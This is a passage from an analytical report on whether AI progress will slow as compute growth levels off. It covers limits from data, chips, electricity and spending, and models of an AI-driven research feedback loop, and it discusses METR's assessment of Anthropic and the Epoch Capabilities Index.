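Suppose a developer wants the strongest possible model by a fixed date, and that better chips and algorithms together multiply what a day of training achieves by G each year. A run of L years must start L years before that date, using technology that is worse by a factor of G^L. Its result is therefore proportional to L ÷ G^L, which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln G. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so G is about 4.05 and the best length for a training run is 0.715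 years, or 8.6 months. On the trend since 2020, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent range from August 2025 to September 2029.

After that, growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Faster progress in algorithms would also make long training runs less worthwhile. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the best length for a run would drop below six months.

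### Text, chips, electricity and money

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about the rest of this decade. It extrapolates compute growth of four to five times a year to a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, a thousand times the compute of the largest models when the report was written. It examines each input and finds no clear obstacle to this growth before 2030, provided investors keep paying.

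Developers could run out of text before any other input. The report estimates the stock of public human-written text at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens. Training sets have been growing 2.7-fold a year and could use up that stock before 2027. Nesov adds that mixture-of-experts models, the newest kind of network, need unusually large amounts of text. These models save compute by passing each token through only some of their parameters, but the best results may require about 240 tokens per parameter in use, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla, a 2022 model. At that ratio, a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, by the rule that compute is six times parameters times tokens. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by early 2025 held about 40 trillion tokens, and repeating text more than about fifteen times adds little.

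The models of 2026 are still far from that problem. By the same rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 63 trillion tokens, and a developer could get there by using 40 trillion twice. Developers can also train on images, audio and video, which might expand the stock tenfold, and on text that models generate. For example, *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens to train its R1 model with reinforcement learning. Pretraining has also kept improving. OpenAI's figures, reported by the newsletter thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, show little change in pretraining loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a large fall by GPT-6.2. OpenAI measured this on a small sample of text, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Still, a shortage of text now looks more likely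 to change how developers train their models than to stop them.

The world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. Some production is still accelerating. Broadcom doubled the compute it shipped as TPUs, Google's AI chips, between the second and third quarters of 2026. Training runs can grow faster than total capacity for a while because a run in 2025 used only about 2.5 per cent of that capacity while it was under way. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and capacity 2.6-fold, a single run would need every AI chip in the world by about 2032. The limit would take effect well before then, because developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. New supply takes years to arrive. Nesov expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, a system announced for 2027, to reach data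 centres in bulk only in 2029, and a factory that a chipmaker commissions now will open around 2031.

Electricity is likely to become a constraint around 2030. The largest runs of 2025 drew over 100 megawatts. If that grew 2.1-fold a year, the largest runs would draw about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants can generate. Individual sites are much smaller. Abilene's developer aimed for 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, and Epoch AI's lead-time study projected that Meta's Hyperion site would reach more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Developers can spread a run across several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, and can install gas generators or solar panels with batteries. *AI in 2030* therefore projects runs of at least several gigawatts, but says that anything beyond the low gigawatts might be too difficult to organise by 2030. Many present models need far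 less power. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts, and 100,000 of its chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

Money is the hardest of the four limits to avoid. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. It paid $433 million in all of 2023. If its spending grew fourfold a year, the annual rate would reach $640 billion in late 2028 and more than $2.5 trillion in late 2029. With threefold growth, it would still pass $1 trillion in late 2029. *AI in 2030* argues that revenue could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars, because AI developers' sales had been roughly tripling each year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that revenue growth was speeding up in 2026. But customers would have to spend trillions of dollars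 a year to support the present growth in compute beyond 2029. A loss of confidence among investors, or local opposition to data centres, could end that growth sooner.

*AI in 2030* and Nesov disagree less than they appear to, because the report examines whether scaling can continue to 2030, while Nesov considers what happens afterwards. Continuing to 2030 would itself require investment to grow so large that multiplying it further would be much harder.

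### From slower compute to slower progress

How much would a slowdown in compute reduce the growth of AI's abilities? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, answer this with a model that has two equations. The first relates a model's time horizon to its training:

horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A measures how much the algorithms multiply its value. If new methods do the same job with half the compute, A doubles. F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones, describes research output:

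rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing both sides of the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, and A settles into that pattern within months when E is growing quickly. From then on:

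growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Algorithmic progress depends on growth in experimental compute. A laboratory that runs the same number of experiments every year finds fewer and fewer improvements relative to what it already has.

Next, let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when A × C rises by 1 per cent. The growth of the horizon is then γ times the combined growth of C and A. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate:

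growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates. Within the model, this means that γ was constant and that F is a power law, so each doubling of its input multiplies its output by the same factor. If the power law continues to hold, the horizon's growth rate will stay proportional to compute's, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon will too.

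Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so A stays fixed while C varies. If the law holds, the horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation across 30 data points. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which leaves the biggest ones short of data. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9 per cent. The fitted γ is about 0.45, so ten times the compute with unchanged algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

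The evidence is limited, because it covers only two families and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They also found signs of diminishing returns, since a curve that allows γ to fall as compute grows fits slightly better. Under that curve, a slowdown would delay one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. If compute growth stayed unchanged, a model would reach a 50 per cent success rate on one-month tasks in 2029, but under OpenAI's plans it would do so in 2033. An 80 per cent success rate would come seven years later than it would on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

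Those calendar dates already look too late, because horizons have grown faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. The proportionality is more useful. Suppose compute growth falls from 3.5-fold a year to the 1.55-fold of Nesov's milder path. The ratio of the two growth rates is ln 1.55 ÷ ln 3.5, or about 0.35, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 7 ÷ 0.35, or 20 months. Moving from 16-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, requires 3.4 doublings, or about two years at the old rate and nearly six at the new one. If the doubling time before the slowdown were four months, the same step would take a little over three years instead of just over one.

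### Does compute or labour limit research?

All of this assumes that research is limited by how many experiments can be run, not by how many people there are to think of them. Whitfill and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that it rules out rapid progress from software research alone. They also drop it and test a version where research needs both compute and labour. With estimates for OpenAI and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The result hardly changes because compute is still used in both training and experiments.

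The assumption matters much more if algorithms improve regardless of compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, treats progress as the product of three separate trends: chips improve 1.5-fold a year, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold. If investment stopped growing, the other two would still produce 4.5-fold progress a year. The assumptions give very different delays when applied to the worked example.

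| Assumption | Doubling time | Time from 16-hour to 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 3.5-fold a year | 7 months | 2.0 years |
| Growth falls to 1.55-fold; algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year | 11 months | 3.0 years |
| Growth falls to 1.55-fold; research needs compute and labour, and staff grows 1.6-fold | 16 months | 4.4 years |
| Growth falls to 1.55-fold; research needs only compute | 20 months | 5.6 years |

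The third row also shows that, with the same estimates, research labour would have to grow about 8.6-fold a year to make up for the missing compute and avoid a slowdown altogether. No company can hire at that rate, so only AI systems that do research themselves could supply that much labour.

Part of the evidence now available from inside a leading developer counts against the compute-only assumption. In an eleven-week investigation, METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. In the Whitfill model, progress cannot nearly double in speed if all compute keeps growing at the same rate.

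However, training compute is only one of the two kinds of compute in that model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45, so ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times both makes it ten times as fast. After including the growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent.

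Outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence how much AI progress depends on growing compute. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has also bought compute so quickly that its researchers have not had to work with a nearly fixed supply. An absence of bottlenecks while spending quadruples every year is weak evidence about what would happen if spending levelled off. The assumption that progress depends only on compute is probably too strict, but the idea that research needs no extra compute looks even less plausible.

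### Small training runs and large budgets

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and many of them far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. In early 2025 Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ FLOP but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

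The disclosure counts against equating progress with ever larger training runs. Anthropic's models improved faster than before, though most were trained with no more compute than the biggest runs of two years earlier. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, 0.876, but scores only 137.

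Better algorithms also contribute to progress. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown told investors in a presentation that the company accumulates "multipliers", and that a multiplier of four means training the same model with a quarter of the compute. The company's chart of these multipliers rises steeply from July 2024 to October 2026. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that the vertical axis has no numbers and that a footnote describes the points as illustrative. Outsiders therefore can't use the chart to work out how much compute the multipliers replaced.

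The disclosure is much less of a problem for the view that total compute matters. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month at typical efficiency, and by Nesov's figures, building such a cluster costs $4 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic spends about twice that every quarter, so final training runs can account for only a small part of its budget. The rest goes to experiments, serving customers and other training. Whitfill and colleagues similarly assume, in one of their checks, that the final run takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute. That share may vary widely. Epoch AI compared two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found no clear pattern. If Anthropic found its multipliers through experiments that needed several times more compute each year, new ones would become harder to find once that growth ended.

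Recent training runs have also been small enough that developers may be able to keep enlarging them for a few years after total compute stops multiplying. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov estimates that a data centre like the one at Abilene could train a model with forty times that much, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in three and a half months. At 3.5-fold growth a year, training runs would take about three years to reach that size, and nobody would need to build a larger site before then. But chips that are busy with a giant training run cannot run experiments or serve paying customers at the same time, so developers would have to do less research or sell less.

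## The view that AI research by AI will keep progress going

AI companies can't hire researchers fast enough to make up for slower growth in compute, but they may be able to use AI models as additional researchers. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, progress partly sustains itself. This *research feedback loop* is the main reason to expect AI to keep improving quickly after growth in compute slows.

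Many people call the loop recursive self-improvement, but some mean any help that AI gives to AI research, and others mean a process with no people in it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the more precise question of whether AI's progress could keep speeding up with no further growth in staff or compute. AI would not have to do all the research for that to happen. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it.

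### An avalanche in pretraining

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most discussion of the loop misses its most important part, research on pretraining. In a post for OpenAI, Pachocki points out that new abilities have tended to appear as pretraining loss fell, although nobody knew beforehand which abilities would come at which level. At a loss of about 0.99, OpenAI's models could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91 they could reason usefully in steps, and below 0.8 they became very strong in mathematics and cybersecurity. A better pretraining method could therefore improve almost everything a model does.

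The precedent for this view is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, after which major results arrived one after another. Pachocki argues that deep learning could change just as suddenly, because researchers in that field have often missed simple ideas for years, which makes an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027. Patel drew the same comparison with mathematics in November 2026. According to Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, Patel thinks that AI will soon do the research that produces its successors and that this process has already begun.

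The comparison has a weakness, which Pachocki partly concedes. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing an idea about pretraining requires training models with it, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. OpenAI also credits most of the steep fall in its pretraining loss during 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Pachocki has an unusually good view of AI research, but the avalanche is still an extrapolation from a different field.

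### When the loop sustains itself

The research-output equation in the previous section counted only the compute used for experiments. To include AI labour, replace that compute with research effort, R, which combines people, AI systems and experiments:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is still the efficiency of the algorithms, β still measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ now measures how much extra effort helps. Better algorithms also raise R, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. Suppose that each 1 per cent rise in A raises R by *s* per cent, while staff and compute stay fixed. Then R is proportional to A^s, and dividing both sides by A gives:

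growth rate of A ∝ A^(sλ − β)

If the exponent is positive, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is negative, every improvement makes the next one come later. The sign depends on a single number:

strength of the loop = s × λ ÷ β

Progress speeds up when the strength is above 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and fades when it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition in a more general form.

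Suppose that AI does all the research and that compute is not a bottleneck. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *s* is 1. If λ is also 1, each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before it. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months. Its first three rows show the results for three values of β, and the last row adds a bottleneck.

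| Case | Months for each of five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck, β = 0.5, strength 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| No bottleneck, β = 1, strength 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| No bottleneck, β = 1.5, strength 0.67 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 months |
| Experiments are a bottleneck, β = 0.5, strength falls from 1.6 | 12, 10.7, 10.7, 12, 14.8 | 60 months |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so some other limit would have to slow progress before then. In the third row, progress never stops, but a 32-fold gain in efficiency takes more than eleven years.

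Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, eight for thinking and programming and two for experiments on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the AI labour cuts the project to six weeks, and quadrupling it cuts it to four. The experiments are a bottleneck, so no amount of labour can cut the project below two weeks, and research can never run more than five times as fast as it did at the start. The speed of research is R = 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ A + 0.2), where A is the amount of AI labour, starting at 1. The loop begins with a strength of 1.6, which falls to 1 once efficiency has quadrupled and to 0.4 once it has risen 16-fold. Progress accelerates for 23 months and then slows, and the seventh doubling takes 26 months. An observer who saw only the first two years could easily mistake the acceleration for the start of a runaway process.

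More chips would ease the bottleneck. Under the rule Whitfill and colleagues used, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.4-fold a year if β were 0.5 and experimental compute grew 1.55-fold a year.

A loop weaker than 1 can still matter a great deal. When staff and compute are also growing, and the strength stays constant, the long-run growth of A is:

(λ ÷ β) × growth from staff and compute ÷ (1 − strength)

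A loop strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, and a strength of 0.65 nearly triples it. At 0.65, progress with research inputs growing 1.55-fold a year would be about as fast as progress with no loop and inputs growing 3.5-fold a year. But progress would still depend on growth in those inputs, and if that growth rate then halved, so would the rate of algorithmic progress. Only a loop with a strength of 1 or more could sustain progress without growing inputs.

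### What AI does in the laboratories

OpenAI published the most detailed figures on its own research in September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

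The 3.1 figure measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it means 24.8 hours of agent activity, across many agents running at once, for each eight-hour human workday, and that an agent that spends six hours on a mistake adds six hours to the total. OpenAI's data on results are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's staff ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more compute.

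At Anthropic, engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If other work strictly limited research, Kwa reasons, programmers would have had no use for so much extra code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A reader who replied to Kwa suggested that faster coding may let a team test more ideas without finding good ones much more often.

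Survey estimates of how much AI helps workers vary widely. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

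A controlled trial would normally settle this disagreement, but trials have become hard to run. When METR (2026) asked software developers to do some tasks with AI and some without, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the work where AI helps most, and probably understated AI's effect.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

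METR's investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is the best outside evidence on whether this activity makes models improve faster. According to extracts that thezvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and spending on agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items as too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

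On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released.

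Part of the case for crediting AI is that growth in training compute had not sped up, so something else must explain the acceleration. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally before, and compute's contribution stayed the same, algorithms must now be improving about 2.8 times as fast for total progress to reach 1.9 times its earlier rate. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR puts AI's share of the acceleration at 80 per cent, while Tadepalli puts it at less than half. METR's figure is very uncertain, and METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

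In informal polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR put little weight on this figure, the most dramatic it collected, because users had answered quickly and because a person can get through much more work without the whole company advancing at that rate. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

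The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which can be graded by computer or against clear rules. Progress on these tasks may overstate how much more useful a model has become for other work. Infobae reports that METR also considered that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic cut so much from METR's report of about 100 pages. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

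Still, the investigation suggested a larger speedup than Anthropic had publicly reported. In an August risk report, the company had said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR examined the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

### Is the loop strong enough?

A company can move twice as fast without a self-sustaining feedback loop. Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout, which could explain some of its speedup, and a useful new tool may also bring a one-time jump. If AI doubles research effort once and then stops improving as a research tool, progress runs twice as fast at first, then slows again as ideas get harder to find.

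Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength from public data. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year, which makes the return to research, λ ÷ β, about 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

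They then compared two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 from 2026. If AI gave researchers no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity rose by about 9 per cent for each point. The strength would then be a little over 0.5, and the loop needs 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With a twofold gain, the strength would be only about 0.3. Reaching 1 would have required nearly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

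The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, this corresponds to a gain in research effort of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points. Much of the difference between the two estimates could therefore depend on how productive AI has made researchers.

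Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and doubts only that it will run away. A self-sustaining process would have to string together many tasks that each take people weeks or months, while the agents at OpenAI still need help with much shorter ones. Naam also points to an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none autonomously. This is good evidence against full automation in 2026, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because AI can also speed up research by assisting people. Over the long run, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the rate of algorithmic progress by only 11 to 25 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless much of the acceleration was temporary or had other causes.

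All these estimates are sensitive to their inputs. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall below 8 per cent a point. But faster algorithmic progress in 2026 probably also reflects faster growth in research effort, which would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

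### Bottlenecks, and the replies to them

Even a loop with a strength above 1 could weaken as it ran, as in the worked example. Human judgement is one possible constraint. If AI can write code and run tests but cannot tell which questions are worth asking, the need for researchers with good judgement will limit the pace. OpenAI's finding that agents do almost no high-level planning is consistent with this. Anthropic's tests suggest that the gap may be closing. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. However, choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research programme.

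Limited compute can slow the loop because AI researchers need chips to run on, to test their ideas, and to train models with the resulting methods. The need for training compute may be the hardest to avoid, because some algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. According to work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pretraining algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. If automated researchers found a method that needed a hundred times the available compute, they couldn't use it until enough chips were available.

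One reply is that researchers looked for methods that suit large models because compute was growing. If compute had been scarce, they would have had more reason to look for methods that need less of it, and automated researchers could do the same in a slowdown. Another reply is that better models earn money, which companies can spend on more chips. This economic feedback loop is slower than the one in software because companies have to build data centres, but it is already helping AI companies' budgets grow.

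Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI, expects a longer wait than Patel does, partly because of the historical record. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how much past research effort improved software. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the studies in which accumulated progress was not enough by itself to make further progress accelerate. Ideas became harder to find, so sustained growth needed more and more researchers. Erdil's other reason is that a lack of suitable data could hold back AI's abilities, as Erdil argued in 2025 with Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. An automated laboratory can rewrite a training program overnight, but it cannot produce a record of how people handle a difficult client or run a factory for a year that quickly.

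The historical record comes from a time when software did not supply research labour, so it does not settle the question. It measures how fast ideas get harder to find, but not whether AI labour can grow faster than that. The need for data is a stronger objection. Much recent progress has come from better data, including tasks built for reinforcement learning, many of which people still make. AI systems could help design these tasks, most easily where a program can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier research in which most algorithmic progress let models learn more from the same amount of data. If that continues, data would constrain progress less than Erdil expects.

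AI may also speed up only part of the research. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if that one became free, the total cost would only halve. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Such gains would produce a burst of progress that ends when the easy parts are done, unless AI also learned to improve the rest.

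The narrow form of the loop seems the most plausible in the near term. Optimising an algorithm has a clear score, much like mathematics and programming, so AI may keep getting better at it without improving as quickly at work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this uneven acceleration is more likely than a broad one. The acceleration could still spread if, for instance, automated researchers found a way for models to learn from a few examples on the job, which would remove one of the main weaknesses critics cite in predicting a plateau.

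### The missing measurements

METR's finding of no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic covers only the next 12 months, and METR is not confident in it because its view changed several times as new information arrived. Nobody outside the companies can make a more reliable assessment, because the most important figures are not public. No developer has disclosed what share of its research budget goes to running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, but OpenAI did not give the starting level, so the share may still be small.

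It is also unclear how well extra labour can replace missing experiments. The answer largely determines whether the loop would continue through a slowdown in compute, but an earlier attempt to estimate it from the behaviour of AI companies was inconclusive. Benchmark scores alone cannot settle the question. METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring research agents that estimating AI's share of an improvement requires first estimating what people and training compute contributed, and that the evidence is available only after the better model exists.

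Developers could directly measure the trade-off between AI labour and compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers brought nearly as much progress as doubling both, automated research could sustain much further progress after growth in compute slowed. If it brought little, AI's improvement of itself would slow along with growth in the supply of chips.

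## What the measurements of capability show

The three views imply different trends in measured ability. If current methods are nearly exhausted, ability should already be levelling off. If progress depends on growth in compute, ability should keep rising at the same pace until about 2028 and then rise more slowly. If AI has begun to drive its own improvement, the rise should be speeding up. Most attempts to tell which is happening rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons and pretraining loss. All three had improved a great deal by late 2026. But from 2023 to 2025 OpenAI's published loss barely changed while the other two climbed, so anyone looking for signs of a stall needs to know what each one measures.

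### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks wear out. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can't rise any further, and researchers have to write a harder test whose scores mean something different. The ECI joins about 50 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* introduced the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

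expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the S-shaped function that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons. Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope times the gap (ability minus difficulty) is 2, the expected score is 88 per cent, and if it is −1, 27 per cent. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability sharply. Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores connect the benchmarks.

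The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. GPT-5 first scored 2.7 and now scores 150, only because Epoch changed the scale (Lewis 2026, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*). A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15 per cent more ability than a score of 130.

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the ten models that set records between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and another to the thirteen reasoning models that have set records since September 2024. The older line rises by about 6 points a year and the newer one by about 14. In the data of 1 September, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score, 162.5 (90 per cent range 159 to 166). On the older trend, no model would have reached that level until about 2029. Two models released in July, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came within two points of the record.

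Those data don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. If the newer line has held, the best score should have been about 169 by early December. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chart of its own version of the index ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, and scoring them mainly on how well they predicted the next six months. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two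 to three times as fast as the others. Some smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its exact shape.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the results best. Models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not targeted such conditions in their reinforcement learning. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

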